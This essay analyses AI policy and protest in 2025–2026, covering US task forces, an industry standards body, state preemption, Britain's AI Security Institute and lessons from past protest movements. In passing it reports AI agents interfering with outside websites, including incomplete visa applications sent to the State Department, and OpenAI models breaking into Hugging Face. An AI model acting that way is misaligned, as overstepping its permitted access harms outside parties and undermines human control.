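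The Force held its first meeting in mid-October. It adopted a charter and commissioned the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks leads, to study risks from cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control over models, as RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported. Clayton said the members had agreed on a way to carry out the accord and stay "in dialogue with those frontier labs". He did not mention a similar arrangement for public interest groups. The Force's report is not due until early February 2027, so the promised outreach could still follow, though it would be consultation at best on Arnstein's ladder.

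Clayton often uses security language. In an interview after the meeting, he warned of spying and of competition from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. But the Force's agenda is broader than his title suggests. Its report is supposed to cover civil liberties, and under its charter the Force will reportedly consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches to the government. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that Clayton was considering mandatory reporting after AI agents had interfered with outside websites, including one case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department.

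Campaigners have asked for mandatory incident reports for years, and they may now get them from a body that has given them no seat. If so, the accidents of the summer probably did more to bring this about than the letters of August and September. Security officials have an obvious use for incident reports but may have no reason to publish them. If a law sent every report to the government in secret, campaigners would get part of what they asked for but couldn't check whether companies were complying.

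Members of Congress also criticised the Force from outside. Trahan complained that it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Gottheimer doubted that it would produce real protections. The Justice Department adopted the security frame too, and on 5 November it created its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Engadget expected the newly elected Democratic majorities in Congress to investigate technology companies' dealings with Trump. Those investigations would give critics a venue that he does not control, even though the administration had not softened its language.

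### A standards body that the companies would run

While the White House kept its framework private, the largest developers were planning their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. They planned to launch it without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

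Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had originally wanted a joint body with the government. The White House had drafted an order to create one, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. The plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Both the three companies and their competitors had good access to the White House.

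The new body would set rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release, and accredit the auditors who check the companies. Accreditation matters most to outside critics, because it could let a standards body that companies fund decide who counts as a competent critic of those companies. This is the kind of boundary work that Gieryn described. The model for the plan is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. But Austin points out that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, and the AI body would have no equivalent supervisor.

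The reported candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who advises the government's AI standards centre. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list. If people like these took the posts, independent safety researchers would gain real access to the companies' rule-making, while a union or civil rights lawyer might have no more than before. Some people in the industry worried that the standards would become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source developers.

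### State legislatures as another way in

Critics with little access to the White House have often had more success in the states. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate, again citing the race with China. According to PYMNTS's *Coalition Asks US House to Reject Freeze on State AI Regulations*, a coalition of organisations argued that states had to protect people from discrimination and other dangers because Congress had failed to do so. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the measure from a budget bill.

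This was a serious defeat for an argument backed by the president and much of the technology industry. But civil society groups had powerful allies, including Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties, who wanted to keep their own authority. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, also feared that the measure would block state laws protecting children and musicians. The vote made senators' opposition look stronger than it was, because Cruz himself joined the majority once he had clearly lost. Several of the largest companies supported a freeze, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called it too blunt.

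The administration tried again in December 2025, when Trump threatened to withhold broadband funding from states whose AI laws he considered obstructive. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a plan for a single national policy. Fox News' *White House unveils its first national AI framework* quotes the plan's argument that states should not regulate AI development because it has "key foreign policy and national security implications". Yet Business Standard's *Trump unveils AI policy urging single federal law over state rules* noted that the four-page document barely discussed national security. Here the security framing served mainly as an argument about which institution should regulate AI. If Congress accepted it, critics would lose the chance to influence policy through state legislatures, where they had been most successful, without anyone having to show that a state law had endangered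 the country.

Outside groups disagreed about the plan. The chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said it offered "no path to accountability" (Hadas Gold, CNN, *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI*, 2026). The Consumer Federation of America thought the plan's promises to protect people from scams did not make up for overriding state laws. But a coalition led by the free-market group Americans for Prosperity had already asked for a temporary national rule, arguing in the *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) that a time limit would give Congress room to write a better law while existing laws continued to apply. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the main American business lobby, the Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the plan. Civil society groups wanted different venues, so we can't say that civil society as a whole gained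 or lost from the change.

Amba Kak, who helps to run the AI Now Institute, predicted in the institute's *Trump's AI action plan to mix tech industry wishlist* that when campaigners ask about jobs, water or children, officials will reply, "But what about China?" Her prediction fits much of the administration's language. The Senate vote shows that the security argument does not always work, especially when state politicians are protecting their own power.

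In California, critics helped write a law on frontier AI, which they had not managed in Congress. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Two of the groups that sponsored SB 1047 also sponsored SB 53, but the critics had dropped some of their strongest demands, and at least one large developer, Anthropic, endorsed the bill.

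City governments are easier for outside critics to access, but they have much less power over AI development. In October 2026, the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks. Witnesses included people from AI laboratories and recently departed employees. A council can give such witnesses a public platform, but it has little say over how a company in San Francisco trains its models.

### When Britain replaced "safety" with "security"

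The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. This looks like a natural experiment, because the same organisation existed before and after an official change of frame. The institute grew out of the taskforce that Sunak praised before the Bletchley summit. It tests models and advises the government, but does not regulate companies.

The government changed the institute's focus as well as its name. When it launched the institute in 2023, the subjects for testing included biased outputs and discrimination. In 2025 it said that the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, which is responsible for policing. A researcher who studied unfair hiring software would now find it harder to argue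 that the institute should listen to her.

This is good evidence that the government narrowed the range of expertise it considered relevant when it adopted the security frame, but much weaker evidence that critics lost access, because they had little access before. Just after the Bletchley summit, Marsh was already urging the new institutes to study social and environmental harm and to find ways to include citizens' views. People who work on biological weapons or loss of control, including many AI safety researchers, may have found the renamed institute as welcoming as before.

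Other changes could also explain the narrower agenda. Labour, which had replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, wanted AI to speed up economic growth. In January 2025 it published a plan to attract data centres and use AI more in public services. Companies had been lobbying for light regulation, and on the day of the name change the government announced a partnership with Anthropic. International rivalry mattered too. Three days before the name change, Vance had criticised European regulation at the Paris summit, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. If the government wanted good relations with Trump, it had a reason to drop the word "safety" whatever it thought of outside critics.

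The American institute's change of name four months later also followed a change of government, and the Trump administration was even more concerned with competition, so it does not help to separate these explanations. If both institutes became less open, the same political shift could have caused both that and the new names.

A better test would compare records of access before and after February 2025. British ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations, and the institute's partners and grants are partly public. A researcher could count how often civil rights groups, safety organisations and companies appear in these records, then do the same for a British body that works on AI but kept its name, such as the data protection regulator. If civil rights groups appeared less often only at the institute, the change of framing would be a more likely cause. If they appeared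 less often at both, the change of government or the pursuit of growth would better explain the decline.

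## Arguments from past movements to AI safety campaigns

Campaigns to slow down AI are only a few years old, so there is little direct evidence of what they can achieve. Their supporters and opponents often argue from older movements instead. They choose past campaigns against a technology, estimate how much difference those campaigns made, and ask whether AI resembles the technology in the ways that mattered. The last step is usually the hardest, because two technologies can look alike and still give outside critics very different opportunities.

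### Putting numbers on past protests

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) responded to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Suleyman had argued that general-purpose technologies such as electricity eventually spread whatever anyone does, and that AI will too. Harrison thought this was the wrong comparison, because individual inventors developed many of those technologies, whereas a few very rich companies are building frontier AI while the United States and China compete. Harrison therefore looked for technologies with similar commercial or strategic value that people had similar reasons to restrain, and estimated how much protest, including open letters and other public advocacy, had affected each.

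The estimates below are in percentage points. The last column gives another likely influence on each outcome, in most cases one that Harrison mentions.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest | Another likely influence |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's stronger climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 | Official scientific advice |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard test of equipment for cooling the planet | 30–60 | None that Harrison considers strong |
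| Europe's de facto moratorium on new genetically modified (GM) crops, late 1990s | 30–50 | Food scares |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 | His own dislike of nuclear weapons |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a similar British experiment | 10–30 | A conflict of interest over a patent |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011–23 | 10–30 | The Fukushima accident |
| National bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | 5–25 | New scientific evidence |
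| Nuclear arms treaties after the freeze campaign | 5–15 | Gorbachev's wish for arms reductions |
| Kazakhstan's nuclear disarmament, 1990s | 5–15 | American money and technical help |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons, 1960s | 1–15 | Cost and doubtful military value |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 | Profitable substitutes |

Each figure is Harrison's judgement of how many percentage points the protests added to the probability of the outcome. For example, if Europe's moratorium on GM crops had a 70% chance with the protests, an effect of 30 to 50 points means it would have had a 20% to 40% chance without them.

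Harrison estimates how much protest raised the probability of a moratorium, which is different from the chance that protest caused the moratorium that happened. The midpoint estimate of 40 percentage points could mean, for example, that a moratorium would occur in 70 of 100 similar histories with protests and in 30 of 100 without. If protest never prevents a moratorium, it made the difference in 40 of those 70, or about 57%. But if a moratorium would occur in 95 of 100 histories with protests, the same effect means protest made the difference in 40 of those 95, or about 42%. Harrison gives only the difference between the two probabilities, so we can't tell from the estimates how likely Europe was to have a moratorium without protests.

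Harrison originally estimated the effect of protest by subtracting the probability of the event without protest from 100%. Jobst Heitzig objected in a comment that an event can happen without having been certain, so this method overstated the effect by an unknown amount. Harrison agreed and edited the post, but did not explain in the reply whether the edits changed the numbers.

The ranges record one person's judgement and are not statistical confidence intervals. Harrison spent two to four hours on most cases, though much longer on GM crops, and disclosed having taken part in AI protests. Some of the evidence is only suggestive. For example, Reagan told his secretary of state in 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that both countries eliminate all their nuclear weapons. This suggests that he was thinking about political pressure, but we can't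 use it to judge whether 20 to 40 points is a better estimate than 5 to 10.

The estimates are still useful for comparing outcomes. Harrison thinks protest had much less effect on the nuclear treaties than on Reagan's rhetoric, and less effect on the international CFC rules than on the earlier national bans. Campaigners who want the United States and China to ban the most advanced AI are seeking the kind of outcome that Harrison thinks protest has affected least.

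### Money, strategic value and the choice of cases

Mikhail Samin, another commenter, argued that none of these movements had faced companies that could spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Harrison replied that actual spending matters more than potential spending. American biotechnology companies had spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, which Harrison thought probably exceeded AI lobbying at the time. Samin countered that US technology lobbying had reached $957 million in 2023, though only part of it concerned AI.

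Harrison's comparison has weakened since then. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported in April 2026 that Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, claimed to have raised $140 million. That is about as much as the biotechnology companies spent over six years, without adjusting for inflation. But money only weakly predicts success in lobbying, so campaigners' task is now harder but not hopeless.

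Samin also argued that policymakers saw none of the other technologies as uniquely important to national competitiveness. Harrison thought this was too strong, since some Swedish politicians had considered nuclear weapons essential to national security and Reagan's advisers had resisted arms control. But Harrison accepted that AI may be more strategically important than any of the examples. This is a serious difference, because Sweden could give up a weapon of doubtful use more easily than the United States could give up a lead over China.

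The choice of cases creates two opposite biases. The commenter EcologyInterventions pointed out that people may forget successful protests because the abandoned technology looks doomed in hindsight, and Harrison agreed. But Harrison also selected cases in which someone had restrained the technology, so the list cannot be used to estimate how often protest fails.

Harrison leaves out a group of cases that is particularly relevant to critics of AI. A study by Redden and colleagues, which Harrison cites, covers 61 automated decision systems that Western governments cancelled between 2011 and 2020, including software for detecting fraud and recognising faces. Protest was important in many of these cancellations. Harrison excludes them because governments had adopted the systems to save effort, not to win a commercial or military race. The exclusion is reasonable for someone who wants to stop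 frontier AI, but these cases may be the best precedents available to a group that campaigns against automated welfare decisions.

### How Europe turned against GM crops

Harrison considers GM crops an especially useful comparison because powerful companies expected large profits from them and no disaster had shown them to be dangerous. Before 1996, most Europeans paid little attention to the technical reviews that decided whether a crop was safe. In 1996, the British government acknowledged that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, and American GM soya began to arrive in Europe. Scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997. The disease and the cloning made people more suspicious of industrial food and genetic science, although neither involved GM crops.

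Environmental groups, consumer organisations, farmers and religious groups campaigned together against GM food. They argued less about the probability of harm than about whether it was right for a company such as Monsanto to change people's food for profit. Some activists destroyed field trials, while others pressed supermarkets to remove GM ingredients, which British supermarkets began to do in 1998. Several national governments were sympathetic, including those of France and Germany, where Green parties were in the ruling coalitions. In June 1999 five EU governments declared they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter labelling rules.

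The campaign against GM foods shows that critics can get past a technical framing of the debate without winning the technical argument. Scientists broadly agree that the GM foods on the market are as safe as other food, so the critics' success doesn't show that they were right about safety. Geoffrey Miller, a commenter who supports an AI pause, thought campaigners should learn from the movement's methods even if its goals were misguided. The victory was also limited, because the EU still imports large quantities of GM animal feed, as Samin pointed out to Harrison.

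Powerful companies expect large profits from AI, as they did from GM crops, but the European campaign against GM crops succeeded for reasons that may not apply to AI. Companies needed approval before they could sell a GM crop in Europe, so a few governments could stop new products by refusing to agree. An American AI company generally does not need approval to train a model. European shoppers also gained little from GM food and could easily buy something else, whereas many people find AI systems useful and would notice losing them.

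### Expert lobbying or a mass movement?

Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest, and PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models, think AI safety advocates have relied too heavily on experts. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists Biden's executive order, government testing institutes and parts of the EU's AI Act among insiders' achievements. But Trump cancelled the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its rules. On this view, politicians will keep undoing such gains unless enough voters care about them. Felix De Simone of PauseAI's American branch also thinks some insiders are too willing to trust companies that say they care about safety.

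Leicht argued against this strategy in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. His first concern was that a movement would be hard to steer. Good AI policy changes as the technology does, and the demand of a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would already have been unworkable. Supporters also couldn't easily tell whether they were winning, since a lower risk of extinction looks the same as a higher one until something goes wrong. People worried about jobs or the environment might then take over the movement.

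Leicht also expected politicians to dismiss a movement that AI safety donors had paid to create, and to become more suspicious of genuine public support. He thought the public would associate respected experts with "perceived crackpot protesters". He preferred narrower groups with a credible constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned against sexual images of children as well as for AI safety.

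Insiders' gains have been fragile, but a mass movement might not have protected them. The American environmental movement has far more supporters than AI safety does, yet its alliance with the Democrats made laws harder to pass and meant that policy changed with each president, according to *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* by the research group AI Impacts. AI Impacts recommends making allies in both parties and staying out of unrelated disputes, but warns against relying too much on a single case.

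A movement can also help experts already working inside government. In Harrison's account of CFCs, scientists at American agencies pushed for a strong treaty while Friends of the Earth persuaded consumers to boycott aerosols containing them. The British aerosol industry then dropped its opposition to regulation. But manufacturers such as DuPont also expected to profit from substitutes, so it is hard to know how much the boycott added.

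Leicht's worry about steering has some support from 2026. Stop the AI Race, a protest group founded by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, initially demanded only that the head of every major AI company promise to pause if all the others did. According to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), people on its July march also complained about rents, layoffs and environmental damage. But by November the group was demanding a treaty between the United States and China, so its leaders could evidently still change the main demand. They may find this harder if the group becomes much larger.

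The evidence that politicians would see a movement as manufactured is weaker. Leicht noted that Trump administration officials were watching where AI safety groups got their money. His main example was the Senate's 99–1 vote against blocking state AI laws, which he attributed to opposition that looked genuine. That vote shows public opposition can matter, but it doesn't show what would have happened if safety donors had organised more of it. The Belgian experiment on protest found that larger and more united marches impressed politicians, but the researchers did not tell them who had paid for the marches. Varying the funder in a similar experiment would test Leicht's claim fairly directly.

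Supporters of a broad coalition accept some loss of control to gain political power. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress would eventually act on AI, and would leave safety advocates out unless they had organised allies. Existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, so a movement about extinction alone would probably stay small. Leicht objects that a larger coalition might get a law on data centres or child safety and quietly drop extinction, which could happen even if McCoy is right.

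### Do radicals help or harm moderates?

In sociology, the radical flank effect is the effect of a movement's most extreme members on its moderates. Radicals can help moderates by drawing attention to an issue and making moderate demands look reasonable by comparison, but they can also hurt them if people blame the whole movement for what the radicals do.

In 2021 the group Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked the tactic, and the group later declared that it had failed. Based on its research, Social Change Lab credits the group with making insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped moderate organisations win policy changes. This is fairly weak evidence of a positive effect, because Social Change Lab favours movement-building and rising energy prices would have drawn attention to insulation anyway.

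In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported two online experiments, on animal rights and climate change, in which people supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical group in the same movement. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but radical demands did not. Most AI protest groups have radical demands but obey the law, so a group that marches peacefully for a worldwide ban may do little to make a reporting rule look moderate.

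Leicht accepts that radicals can help when the public sees moderates as clearly separate from them. He doubts the public would see that separation in AI safety, where the same donors and people are often involved with both groups. The Center for AI Safety, for example, hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after recordings surfaced in which he had said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted his words.

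In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, Transformer reported, had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published a letter asking for ways to slow development, so the attack had not stopped experts from raising the subject publicly. It may still have discouraged some politicians from meeting protest groups, but the letter is not evidence either way.

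### The employees' letter

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It warned that AI might soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. More than 1,200 people signed it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Encode, the kind of group Leicht recommends, helped organise the letter.

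The open letter's request was modest enough to attract signatories who disagreed about what should happen next. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz stressed that it asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The signatories also left open who would decide when to slow down, which matters a great deal to critics outside the industry.

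*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably to the employees' letter. Altman suggested in an interview that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. The letter came out shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the employees could point to a recent failure when they warned about losing control.

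### Did protest follow?

In Meyer's pattern, protest grows when experts who are losing an argument inside government turn to the public. If AI protest follows this pattern, the summer's warnings should have drawn more people to protests, but the reported numbers do not show an increase so far.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Reported size | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | London | More than 300 | Company heads should publicly support a pause |
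| March | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Each company should promise to pause if the others do |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Between 200 and 400 | The same |
| 17 September | San Francisco | About two dozen | Stop the AI race |
| 14 November | San Francisco and about 20 other cities | About 150 in San Francisco and 100 in Paris | A treaty between the United States and China |
| Late November | London | Hundreds | A pause and tighter regulation |

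Estimates of attendance at the July march vary. Financial Express reported about 400 people, while Hindustan Times reported over 200 in *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. The march took place before the employees' letter and before the public knew about the Hugging Face attack. The small September rally, described in Torrez (2026), *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, is a poor guide to the movement's size because it took place on a Thursday morning. The November figures come from Agence France-Presse's report in La Nación, *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, and the London figures come from Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

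The San Francisco crowd was smaller in November than in July, even though the heads of the leading AI companies had called for slower development between the two protests. The movement may still have grown overall, since the November protest took place in many cities at once. enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»* quotes a Berkeley student who compared the movement to a whisper and urged people to keep whispering together.

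This is a problem for a simple version of Meyer's claim, but the letter may not have been the kind of disagreement he had in mind. His dissenting experts had lost influence over policy, whereas many of the letter's signatories ran AI companies or led their research. They made their request to the government, with their employers' support, instead of asking the public to march. Trump's dismissal of the executives' warnings in September fits the theory better. But the nuclear freeze campaign took a little over two years to fill the streets of New York, so a few months may be too short a test. The voluntary accord between Trump and the companies could also have reassured some people, as arms talks did in the 1980s.

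The protests have had few visible results. Financial Express reported in July that the companies had not directly answered the demand for a conditional pause. Their leaders moved closer to it in September, but the Hugging Face attack and the employees' letter are more likely explanations than the protests. A researcher who compared outcomes with the protesters' preferences might still count the shift as influence. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had already told an interviewer in January, two months before the first San Francisco march, that he thought he would support a collective pause.

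The November demand resembles the nuclear freeze because it would limit American companies only if China accepted limits too. At the San Francisco protest, Zack Davis, a former software engineer, argued that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone. Requiring both countries to accept limits answers this usual security objection to a pause, but it also makes success depend on two presidents whom protesters have little power to pressure.

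Protests connected with AI can become much larger when they concern a particular place. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reported that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines were protesting against a planned technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields, part of an American-led alliance to secure the AI supply chain against China. These protesters did not need a split among AI scientists to mobilize. They would be powerful allies for a campaign against AI companies, but stopping the hub would not stop anyone from building superintelligence elsewhere.
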